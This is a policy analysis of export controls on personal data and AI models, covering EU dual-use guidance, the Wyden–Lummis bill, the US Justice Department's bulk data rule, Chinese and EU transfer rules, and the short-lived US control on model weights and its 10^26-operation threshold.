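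The broker still doesn't need a licence under Article 5, because the histories aren't a dual-use item. The words "specially designed" don't change this. Even if the broker had compiled the file for the security service and included only journalists' phones, the file would contain no instructions or product information and couldn't process data. The guidelines discuss location-tracking devices but not the records they produce, so this result is an inference, though a fairly secure one. Oddly, the broker might need a licence to export a tool for collecting the histories, but not to export the histories themselves.

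The legal analysis is easier when the data and model are sold as part of a complete system, such as a server with a face-recognition model, a search program and five million identity photographs, ready to connect to a city's cameras. The server is plainly a good, so nobody has to decide whether the weights inside it are technology. The guidelines allow a whole system to qualify even if its cameras alone would not. BIS described face-recognition systems similarly in 2020, listing their main components as cameras, data storage, computers and software algorithms, according to Mayer Brown (2020).

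The result now depends on the terms "specially designed" and "covert". A system the company developed to check travellers at a border, where they stand in front of a camera and show a passport, meets neither condition, but one developed to identify people at demonstrations from old street footage may well meet both. The border system doesn't become a cyber-surveillance item just because one buyer secretly points it at a crowd, since the buyer's conduct can't change the main purpose of the design. That conduct may, however, be good evidence that the company was never designing a border system.

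The seller could try shipping the system with an empty photograph store and sending the five million photographs a month later. The guidelines warn exporters about transactions that include items someone could use to "set up, customise or configure" a system known for misuse. This gives an authority reason to look at both deliveries together, but the warning refers to "items", so it doesn't make the photographs need a licence on their own. The authority would do better to deal with the photographs when it considers the server, for example by making the licence conditional on what data the seller supplies.

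### The argument for a broader reading

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that export controls should concentrate on data. They say AI systems use familiar hardware and software, which existing controls already largely cover, but differ from other systems in what they learn from their training data. Information that companies collect for advertising or search can also help an army find and select targets. The paper cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal information in Gaza and, according to the paper, contributed to a significant civilian death toll. It acknowledges that these were not general-purpose commercial models but warns that companies are now offering such models for similar military work.

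This is a persuasive case that personal data is dual-use in the everyday sense. The paper's legal claim is less convincing. Khlaaf and colleagues write that US export law already includes "information and data" among the things it controls, and that the US munitions list may already cover data for some AI weapons. The law does cover data about how a weapon works, but it doesn't follow that it covers data about a civilian's movements because an army could use that data to aim a weapon. Khlaaf and colleagues also propose to "broaden the existing constraints" with explicit restrictions on data for uses such as intelligence, surveillance and command systems. Those restrictions would be unnecessary if the current definitions already covered the data.

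Khlaaf and colleagues also point out that a US executive order restricting certain transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to countries of concern doesn't cover models trained on that data. A company might therefore train a model on records it couldn't sell and export the model instead. The paper points to attacks that can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or extract some of the data from the model's answers.

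The size of the files limits this risk but doesn't remove it. The year of location histories is about 21 times the size of a 140-gigabyte model, so the model couldn't hold an uncompressed copy of every row. But location records compress well because people repeat their movements, and a foreign intelligence service may only want the patterns, which a model could retain. The categories "software" and "technology" aren't good tests for this risk, because it depends on what someone can recover about people.

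Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads ECRA broadly and argues that it authorizes controls on "dual-use technologies like commercial AI". The article also refers to "AI software", so its argument doesn't depend on a single category. Authority to control AI does not itself create a licence requirement, and BIS may have the power to list a model as technology even if no current entry covers it. The argument from ECRA is weaker for a personal dataset, because BIS would first have to show that the data is an item.

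Brockmann is more cautious. He wants governments to publish guidance on when data and models are "required" or "specially designed", and to consider wider controls on military users in high-risk destinations. But he warns that controlling all widely applicable training data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. His approach would probably cover a dataset labelled for a surveillance product but not most of the data that brokers sell.

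China may name training data directly in its export controls. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was consulting companies about tighter controls on AI models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Naming training data would avoid the argument about whether it is "technology". The control could still fail to cover a broker's location file, which becomes training data only when someone uses or prepares it to train a model.

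## What would licensing bulk exports of personal data involve?

The usual definitions of goods, software and technology exclude most personal data, so a government that wants to license data exports has to add a new category to the law. It has to decide which kinds of data to include, how many people's records count as "bulk", which destinations require a licence and whether encrypted data is exempt. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed one set of answers in a bill that Congress never passed. The US Justice Department adopted a different set in a rule that took effect in 2025.

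### The Wyden–Lummis bill

Wyden's office drafted the Protecting Americans' Data From Foreign Surveillance Act in 2021. Wyden and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in 2022 and again in June 2023, with co-sponsors from both parties. They complained that a company in China could legally buy huge databases, according to Vote Smart's *Rubio, Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Protecting Americans' Private Data from Hostile Foreign Governments*.

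The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Americans' Data From Foreign Surveillance Act of 2023* would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), so the Commerce Department would run the new controls with methods it already uses for chips and machine tools. These include is-informed letters, which notify a company that specific exports require a license.

Commerce would first have a year to list the categories of personal data that foreign governments could exploit and that would harm national security if exported in quantity. The bill leaves the choice of categories to Commerce but requires it to consider those that CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, already treats as sensitive, and to let the public comment. Commerce would have to revisit the list at least every five years.

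Commerce would also choose a threshold between 10,000 and 1,000,000 people. An exporter would need a licence once it had sent more than that number of people's data to a restricted country in a calendar year. Companies under common ownership would count as one exporter, and each category could have its own threshold. The bill's effect is hard to predict because the range is so wide. A hospital's patient file could need a licence if the threshold were 10,000, while a threshold of 1,000,000 would let an exporter send records on every resident of San Francisco without one.

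A company that holds data on more than a million people would face a stricter rule for three kinds of recipient. It would need a licence for even one export, however few people the data concerned, if the recipient was:

- the government of a restricted country;
- a company on the Entity List;
- a foreign parent company that, as the exporter knew or should have known, wanted the data to satisfy a restricted country's government.

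The third case fits a Chinese-owned app whose parent in Beijing receives a demand from the authorities.

Under the bill, a "restricted" country is any country that Commerce has not put on a safe list. Exports to safe countries would need no licence, and Congress would have 180 days to block any addition to the safe list. A second list would name countries for which Commerce must refuse a licence unless the exporter proves that the export will do no harm. For other restricted countries, Commerce would refuse only if it found that harm was likely. It would consider the country's privacy, surveillance and export control laws, how its government can compel or pay people to hand over data, and its record of spying on the United States.

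The exemption for encrypted data has two conditions. The key must never go to a restricted country or, with some exceptions, to one of its nationals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must also certify that the encryption can protect the data for as long as it remains dangerous, a period that Commerce would set for each category. BIS's existing exclusion for encrypted technology requires only that the encryption meet a current standard. The bill requires a forecast, which is reasonable in principle but difficult for some data. A genome identifies a person for life, so the institute might have to certify that encryption will withstand computers built fifty years from now.

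The bill would let Commerce treat anonymised data more leniently only if it was confident that a well-resourced government could not identify the people in it, even with stolen data and foreseeable advances in technology. Few sets of location histories would pass, because a year of one phone's movements, even with the name removed, still shows the building where the phone spends every night, which is usually its owner's home.

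Other exemptions cover court orders, people who export their own data, and services that "could not possibly be performed" without the export. The bill would also protect journalism and public records, though the constitutional limits on restricting information extend beyond these protections.

If an app sent covered data abroad without the phone owner's direction, its developer would be liable, and so would managers who knew or should have known that a subordinate had orders to export data illegally. The 2021 draft would also have let victims sue if an illegal export led to their physical harm or to their arrest abroad, according to *The Protecting Americans' Data From Foreign Surveillance Act*, from Senator Wyden's office. The 2023 text does not include this right.

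Every 90 days, Commerce would publish each licensing decision, with the names of the exporter and the foreign recipient, the type of data and the number of people it covers. The public would learn far more about data exports than it now learns about Europe's spyware exports.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it.

### What the United States adopted instead

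In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The order required the Justice Department to write rules on bulk personal data. The final rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect under President Trump on 8 April 2025, except for duties on due diligence, audits and some reports, which took effect on 6 October.

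The rule created the Data Security Program, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes as "what are effectively export controls". That describes its reach fairly, because the Department refused to distinguish access from export. A Chinese analyst who queries a dataset on a server in Virginia has access to it even if the analyst can't download any of it. Whether access to software counts as export is still unsettled.

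The legal basis is less secure than an export control statute would be. The president has to renew the emergency every year, and a later president could revoke the order without asking Congress.

The programme names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons". These include companies based in those countries, foreign companies that they or their governments own by half or more, people who live there, and foreign employees of those governments and companies. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, a fact sheet, gives these thresholds:

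| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Three related kinds of biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

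A file that mixes types of data is subject to the lowest threshold for any of them. Records are counted over the previous 12 months, and anonymised or encrypted records count in full. Two kinds of "government-related data" have no threshold: precise locations inside areas on an official list, and sensitive data that a seller markets as about current or recent government staff.

Most of these numbers are well below the minimum of 10,000 in Wyden's bill. The Department of Justice argued that small samples can support conclusions about a whole population, and pointed out that Meta needs a list of only 1,000 customers, including 100 from one country, to find millions of similar people for an advertiser. But Meta can do this because it already has profiles of those millions, and a foreign agency holding only the 1,000 records does not. The case for a low threshold is stronger for location data,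 because a few hundred phones can belong to the whole staff of a military base.

The rule bans two kinds of transaction with countries of concern and covered persons. The first is data brokerage, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal with a recipient that didn't collect it from the people it describes. This applies to apps that sell their own users' data as well as to professional brokers. The second is any covered deal that gives access to bulk genomic or related biological data, or to blood and tissue samples that could yield it.

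Vendor, employment and non-passive investment agreements are "restricted", which means a company may enter into them if it takes precautions. Suppose an American hospital group hires a Chinese cloud company to store 20,000 patients' records. The hospital group must follow federal security requirements, including encryption, masking and access controls, so that the vendor can't read the records. It also needs a written compliance programme and an annual independent audit, and it must keep records of the transaction for ten years. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*, put the deadline for the first audits and certifications at October 2026.

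Licences play a smaller part here than in Wyden's bill. The Justice Department can issue a general licence for a class of transactions or a specific one for a named deal, if the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments agree. A licence here lifts a ban, which is closer to how sanctions work than to ordinary dual-use controls, under which most applicants get their licences.

### Enforcement and the data-broker statute

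The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that the Justice Department would not prioritise civil enforcement for violations before 8 July 2025 if companies were trying in good faith to comply. Civil penalties can reach $377,700, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violators risk 20 years in prison.

Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) call enforcement "active" in *Act before the notice arrives* but name no case that the Department has brought. They also mention companies that may be waiting to see which industries it targets first, which suggests that there was no prominent case to learn from by August 2026.

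Private plaintiffs have moved faster, even though the rule gives them no right to sue. They rely on a federal wiretapping law that normally allows an interception if one party to the communication consents, as a website does when it installs a tracker. Consent is no defence if the purpose was to commit a crime or a tort, and the plaintiffs argue that the purpose here was to send bulk data to Chinese-linked companies in breach of the rule. According to Anderson and colleagues, a federal court in Illinois refused in June 2026 to dismiss such a suit against the advertising company Index Exchange, though that ruling doesn't establish that anyone broke the rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action over data that Google allegedly shares with the Chinese retailer Temu. Judges may therefore interpret the rule in wiretapping cases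 before the Department tests it in a case of its own.

Congress had already passed a narrower law. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission, which normally handles consumer protection, enforces it.

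The statute has no bulk threshold, so selling even one person's location history violates it. It also counts a company as foreign-controlled at 20% ownership, while the Justice Department's rule generally requires 50%. But it applies only to businesses that sell data they did not collect directly from the people concerned, and it does not cover vendor or employment agreements. The Justice Department cited these gaps in "scope and structure" as one reason for writing its own rule.

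In July 2025 Wyden and Lummis, with Tom Cotton of Arkansas, tried to widen the statute through the annual defence bill. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3187* (2025), would have had the Secretary of State identify further countries where sales of Americans' data were likely to harm national security. Its criteria came almost word for word from the 2023 bill, which Marco Rubio, by then Secretary of State, had co-sponsored. The Senate does not appear to have adopted the amendment.

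### 5,000 phones, then 50,000

Suppose an American broker has bought location histories from app makers. It sells the histories of 5,000 phones in the United States to a company in Shanghai, and those of another 50,000 to the same company a few months later. Each phone has a different owner, and Commerce has listed location as a controlled category under Wyden's bill.

| Sale | Wyden's bill | Justice Department rule | 2024 statute |
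|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 phones | Normally no licence needed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 50,000 phones | Depends on the threshold | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The first sale is below any threshold the bill would allow. The broker would need a licence for it only under the stricter rule for large holders, for example if the broker had data on over a million people and the buyer was on the Entity List. Whether the second sale needs a licence depends on the threshold Commerce picks. At 10,000 the broker needs a licence, and if China is on the list of presumed refusals, the broker almost certainly won't get one. At 100,000 it can sell without one. If both sales fall in the same calendar year, they count together as 55,000.

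Under the Justice Department's rule, 5,000 devices is already five times the threshold. Both sales are illegal without a specific licence.

A broker might split a sale to avoid needing a licence. Suppose Commerce sets the threshold at 10,000 and the broker sends 9,000 histories in December and 9,000 more in January. The bill counts by calendar year, so neither batch needs a licence. The Justice Department would count the batches together because it uses a rolling 12-month period. But the Department adds up sales to the same buyer, whereas the bill would add up everything one exporter sends to the country. Two unrelated buyers in Shanghai could each take 900 histories without crossing the Department's threshold, although its ban on evasion applies if the broker arranged the deals for that purpose. The 2024 statute has no threshold and forbids all of these sales.

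The bill looks much stronger than the Justice Department's requirements when the buyer is in Brazil. Under the bill, a broker exporting data above the threshold would need a licence unless Brazil was on the safe list. The Justice Department requires only a promise in the contract that the Brazilian company won't resell the data to a country of concern.

### AI models that can reproduce the data

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker warned in 2024 that a company barred from selling certain records could train a model on them and export the model instead. The final rule partly prevents this.

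*Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the rule, includes an example in which an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans. The chatbot may be meant only to answer health questions, but it can also reproduce the records when prompted. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This is a prohibited sale of data if the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that subscribers could get at the records, even though the subscription licence never mentions them.

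The rule treats the chatbot in this example as a way to reach the data inside it. The weights never leave the United States, and nobody has to decide whether they are software or technology. By the same reasoning, sending the weights to the parent would be at least as serious, because the parent could then probe the model without the subsidiary's filters or logs.

It is less clear how much a model has to reveal. Suppose a developer trains a model on two million patients' records, and its testers recover 300 of them with 100,000 prompts. At that rate, a buyer would pass the 10,000-person threshold for health data after about 3.3 million prompts, though the rate would probably fall as records repeated. The example refers to what the chatbot "is capable of", so the developer would be unwise to rely on its testers having recovered only 300 records. Refusing to run the tests wouldn't help much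 either, because the rule also covers what a company should have known.

The rule also prohibits deliberate evasion, as in a second example. An online gambling company has an algorithm that picks out impulsive users for advertising and may reveal the identifiers it was trained on. The American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm to get those identifiers, then passes the algorithm to its parent company.

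Both examples depend on someone being able to recover the records. A model could learn to tell a soldier's phone from a civilian's by its movements without being able to reproduce any phone's history. That model would probably fall outside the rule, even though an intelligence service might well prefer it to the raw data.

The rule also has little effect on the wider trade in training data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that policymakers can use existing law to stop American firms from selling AI training data to Chinese labs. The Data Security Program could help only where the data includes enough sensitive personal records, and a set of worked mathematics problems, for example, includes none.

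### Chinese and European rules

China's system is the most similar one in force to Wyden's bill, because officials review large transfers before they happen. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, relaxed its rules in March 2024. A company must now pass a government security assessment before it exports ordinary personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. These thresholds happen to be the two ends of the range in Wyden's bill. Operators of critical infrastructure also need an assessment to export personal data in smaller volumes, and any company needs one to export "important data", a separate category tied to national security and the economy.

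Smaller exports of sensitive data generally need either a certification or a standard contract that the company files with the regulator. Exemptions cover things like online shopping, travel bookings and staff management.

Chinese law counts a person's movements as sensitive. A broker in Shanghai that wanted to sell the location histories of 5,000 phones to an American company would therefore need the contract or the certification, and for 50,000 phones it would need the assessment. China has no equivalent of the bill's safe list, so a transfer to a friendly country is subject to the same thresholds and process as one to the United States.

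The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no bulk threshold for transfers. Its rules protect individuals, so they apply to data from one phone as well as from 50,000. Data can move freely to countries whose privacy protection the Commission has found adequate. China is not one of them, so a European company would normally need standard contract clauses with the Chinese buyer. Since a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the company must also check whether Chinese law would let the authorities override those clauses. This check can be a serious obstacle. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data without establishing that the data had equivalent protection there.

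The two approaches treat consent differently. European law allows some transfers if the person explicitly agrees after being told the risks. The Department of Justice rejected a consent exemption, arguing that privacy law deals with harm to individuals while its own rule deals with the collective effect of everyone's choices. This argument is convincing for location data, because a soldier who agrees to sell a year of location history also reveals where the rest of the unit sleeps, without their agreement. Privacy law is also weaker on anonymised data, which it exempts if nobody can reasonably identify the people in it, while the American rule counts such data in full.

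### Stolen data and data on open sale

Licensing can't recover the large amounts of data about Americans that foreign intelligence services have already stolen, but closing the open market would force adversaries to use slower and riskier methods to get more. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche made the case for closing it in April 2025, asking why an adversary would bother with hacking when it could "just buy it on the open market", according to an article on Mondaq.

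There is good evidence that the market was open. The Department of Justice cites journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker and used them to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of military and security officials. In November 2024, WIRED reported on data on phones in Germany that it had bought from an American broker. It included signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, which reportedly stores American nuclear weapons, and from nearly 2,000 devices at Ramstein. The journalists could use the data to locate the bases' entrances and trace people to their homes.

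These investigations are evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could buy, but they don't establish that one did. They answer much of the "already stolen" objection because troops rotate and guards change shifts, so a stolen file from 2015 is a poor substitute for last month's data. New data can also make old data more harmful, and Wyden's bill would require Commerce to consider this.

Bulk thresholds can also miss small but sensitive files. A file with only the 189 Büchel devices would be far below the threshold of 1,000. The rule would cover it only as government-related data, if the base was in a listed area or the seller advertised the phones as belonging to government staff.

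The Department also cites journalists' discovery in October 2024 that they could track world leaders through a fitness app their bodyguards used. This example supports its case less well, because the rule stops commercial deals and excludes data that is already lawfully and widely available to the public. It would do little about bodyguards who post their runs online.

In its *APA Comments*, the privacy group EPIC traces the problem to the lack of adequate American data protection law, which has left companies free to collect and trade information about tens of millions of people. The rule doesn't cover purely domestic sales, so brokers can go on building the same files and selling them to each other, and each copy gives hackers another chance to steal the data. A limit on collection would fix this problem in a way that an export control can't.

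### Resale through third countries

Data is easy to copy, so a Chinese buyer could ask a company in Cyprus to buy it and pass it on. The Justice Department therefore requires an American company that sells bulk data to any foreign buyer to have the buyer agree by contract not to resell it to a country of concern or a covered person. The company must also report any suspected breach within 14 days. In one example in CustomsMobile, an American app sends users' locations and advertising IDs to an advertising exchange in Europe, and the sale is illegal unless the exchange has agreed not to resell the data in this way.

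The American seller can enforce a contract only if it can find out that the buyer has broken it, and a copied file contains nothing that shows the seller where the copy is. Wyden's bill would have added a legal duty to the contractual one by covering re-exports from one foreign country to another. Officials would have considered whether the first country's laws could prevent such re-exports, but they would have had the same trouble detecting a resale.

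The rule also leaves a gap for the staff of foreign companies. Suppose an American company that sells DNA tests stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud provider that is not a covered person. The provider then hires database managers who live in a country of concern. The rule doesn't prohibit or restrict the storage contract or the hiring, as long as the American company didn't arrange this to get around the rule. The managers may then be able to open files that the company could not legally have sold them.

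A resident of China counts as a "U.S. person" while in the United States, unless the government has named that individual, so giving them bulk data there is not in itself a covered transaction. A broker who flies the buyer in for that purpose still violates the ban on evasion. The deemed-export rule, by contrast, generally treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export. The bill took the same approach but exempted noncitizens with permission to work in the United States.

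### The burden on trade and research

*Comments to DOJ on Proposed Rules for Access to Sensitive Data* (2024), from the technology industry association CCIA, objected that the proposed rule covered deals involving "any access" to the data, without specifying by whom. Read literally, the rule could have applied when a Chinese company sent data to an American one. The final rule covers only access by a country of concern or a covered person.

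Other changes and exemptions exclude much ordinary business from the rules. Payments, online shopping, telecommunications and routine administration within a corporate group, such as payroll, are exempt. Some companies still asked for 12 to 18 months to prepare. The Department of Justice replied that these companies had not identified which transactions they would lose or explained why they couldn't move that business elsewhere, and that some multinationals already kept American data separate from their Chinese operations. That is a reasonable reply to vague complaints, but the multinationals it cites are large firms with compliance departments. A small company with one Chinese contractor has to meet the same audit requirement, even if it can reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose.

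Wyden's bill could have disrupted trade with allies if Commerce was late with its safe list. Commerce would have had a year to propose the list, which would take effect 180 days after it reached Congress. If Commerce used the whole year, the list would take effect about three days before the licence requirement began at 18 months. If Commerce was a week late, an American company might briefly have needed a licence to send its customer records to its own office in Germany. Commerce could not have made an exception for such transfers, because the bill let it create new exceptions only for exports by or for federal agencies.

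For researchers, whether an exchange of data is a covered transaction depends mainly on whether anyone pays. The Department says that a shared interest in a project, or the prospect of writing a paper together, is generally not enough to make it one. Federally funded work is exempt, as are many clinical trials and applications for drug approval.

Privately funded genetics research faces more difficulty because the threshold is so low. An American university would normally break the rule by using a donor's money to pay a laboratory in Beijing to sequence blood samples from 150 volunteers, even if every volunteer had consented. It could apply for a specific licence or send the samples to a laboratory in Seoul instead.

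## How were model weights put on the US control list and taken off it?

On paper, the United States controlled exports of model weights for 22 months. The Biden administration created control-list entry 4E091 in its last days as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026. There are therefore no licences or refusals by which to judge the entry, but its design can be fairly tested against the AI models developers have built since.

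### Why BIS chose weights

BIS started from a 2024 intelligence assessment that AI models could support advanced military operations and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. Its main example was a model that gives amateurs instructions and troubleshooting for chemical or biological weapons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security focused on weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse-engineer much of the rest. Training a new set of weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous tasks.

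The rule's limits on chip exports would make it hard for an adversary to train a leading model, and its licence requirement for weights would make it hard to obtain one that somebody else had trained. BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a company in Brazil could have kept querying an American model whose weights it was not allowed to receive. BIS wanted to delay the spread of weights so that officials could first study the risks of each generation of models.

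### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). Exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country, including allies, and to pass them to someone else within a foreign country.

BIS exempted open-weight models, as well as modified versions of them if the extra training stayed within set limits. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, reasoning that no one would steal a model when they could download a better one for free.

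To apply this second exemption, officials had to work out how many operations it takes to train a model that matches the best open one on a set of widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption made no difference at first.

The answer would have depended on whose training methods the officials assumed. BIS acknowledged in the same rule that closed developers had proprietary techniques that got more out of the same computing power. Suppose open developers needed 3 × 10^26 operations to build their best model, and a closed developer with better techniques built a much stronger one with 2 × 10^26. If officials based their figure on the open developers' methods, the stronger model would have been exempt.

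### Who could receive the weights

The rule named 18 trusted places outside the United States: ten EU countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A licence exception let companies based there, and American companies, receive the weights without applying. The company's headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, mattered more than the location of the server:

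| Where an American developer sends the weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Its own data centre in Germany | No licence, if the storage is secure |
| Its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the storage is secure |
| A German company's data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the storage is secure |
| A Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| A Brazilian company's subsidiary in Germany | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
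| A German company's data centre in China | Licence needed |

"Secure" storage meant storage in a facility that followed three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for approved data centres, whether or not the facility was approved. Those paragraphs had a later deadline, 15 January 2026, so exporters could apparently have used the exception for eight months before the storage conditions applied.

BIS justified the presumption of refusal by pointing to the damage one leak could do. A terrorist group that obtained a leading model's weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and it would be hard to stop the weights from being copied further. The rule's explanatory text at one point applies the presumption to "every license application", but the binding text limits it to recipients with headquarters outside the trusted places.

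Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were not on the trusted list, including Poland, Austria and Portugal. A French company could have kept the weights on a secure server in Warsaw, while a Polish company would have needed a licence to keep them in the same building, and BIS expected to refuse it. This difference is hard to defend on security grounds alone, since the Polish police and the local spies would be the same in both cases. BIS also considered whether a country's firms would use AI to advance the shared interests of the United States and its allies, which is a more political test.

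The entry classed weights as technology, so the deemed-export rule could have required AI companies to get licences for their own foreign engineers. BIS avoided most of this by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the trusted places. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have worked with the weights in California without a licence, though a visiting researcher might have needed one.

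### Weights made abroad and rented chips

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that had never been in the United States. Its foreign direct product rules already applied American law to some foreign goods made with American technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule added one for weights. It treated a data centre as a factory, the advanced chips inside as major components, and the weights as the factory's product.

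Suppose a French company trained a model in Paris with 2 × 10^26 operations on American chips. US export law would have applied to the weights everywhere. The company could have kept them in Paris or moved them to its own secure server in Brazil, but it would have needed an American licence to give them to a Brazilian partner. Fine-tuning the model on chips outside US jurisdiction would not have exempted it, though the rule did not cover a model trained from the start on such chips.

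Foreign companies can also train models inside the United States. If the American subsidiary of a Brazilian company rents chips in Texas, neither training the model nor giving the subsidiary the weights is an export. The subsidiary could then send them to its parent. BIS therefore added a "red flag", one of its official warning signs that a customer may be planning an illegal export.

The warning, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, concerned cloud companies that provide "computing products or services" to help train a model covered by 4E091. It applied if the customer, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside the trusted places. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding and abetting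 the violation. The warning did not prevent the training, and it relied on the customer to answer honestly.

### How the threshold worked

Engineers usually estimate the operations needed to train a language model like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce an output. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

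Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^25, and the entry doesn't cover the model. A buyer would probably struggle to tell the two models apart, but any numerical limit treats some nearly identical cases differently.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, so 1.2 × 10^25 operations of later training would have pushed the smaller run over the threshold, to 1.02 × 10^26. Collecting and curating the training data did not count. A developer that used a large model to write or filter its training text could have argued that those operations were data preparation and should be excluded, even if they greatly improved the resulting model.

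The size of a model's file was a poor guide to whether the entry covered it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate of training operations. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 5.1 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. Its file is still as large as that of a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token.

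Entry 4E091 was odd for a control list because it depended on how much work went into making the product, which nobody can determine from the weights. BIS would have had to rely on the developer's own records. By contrast, the graphite entry in the EU list depends on purity, which a laboratory can measure from a sample.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research showing that, for a given architecture, more training computation goes with better results. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at that level, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

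Counting operations is also convenient for developers. They set a computing budget before training begins, so they can find out whether they will need a licence months before they have a model to test.

### What later models revealed about the threshold

The next generation of capabilities often took less computation than BIS expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations. Some of these were among the most capable models anyone had built. Even if BIS had kept and enforced 4E091, that entry would not have required Anthropic to get a licence to send those models' weights abroad.

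This is a serious failure for a rule that BIS designed for the most advanced models. Kaplan's figures concern one company, and the entry might still have covered competitors that used more computation. But it would then have regulated developers partly by how much computation they wasted. A company with better training methods could have exported a stronger model without a licence, while a less efficient rival would have needed one to export a weaker model.

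The proxy broke down because training methods improved. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The research BIS relied on linked computation to performance for a fixed architecture, so it gave little support for keeping the same threshold for years as methods improved. If improvements cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 by January 2027.

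The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one could only raise the effective threshold, and nothing in the entry lowered it automatically when training became more efficient. BIS could have amended the number, and it promised to consider better measures as they became available, but it would have had to keep guessing how fast companies' secret methods were improving. Outsiders are bad at such guesses; according to Kaplan, public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

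This weakens the rule's limits on chips less than its limits on model weights. Kaplan also describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips for the many experiments that lead to a better method, even if the final training run is fairly small. Limiting chips can therefore slow a rival's research even when the resulting model falls below a threshold based on one training run.

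### Measuring what a model can do

A control based on capability would fit BIS's reasons for wanting one more closely. If the worry is that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, officials could test models for those abilities and list the ones that have them. The entry would then work more like the one for graphite, because it would depend on a property of the product.

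Entry 4E091 already included part of this approach, a comparison with the best open model. BIS could have made that comparison the main test, so that the entry covered any closed model that scored higher than every open one. Such a test would keep up with new training methods, but general benchmarks mix harmless and dangerous abilities. A model might be the world's best at translation and mathematics while offering a weapons maker nothing new, and a small biology model might offer something new despite a low overall score.

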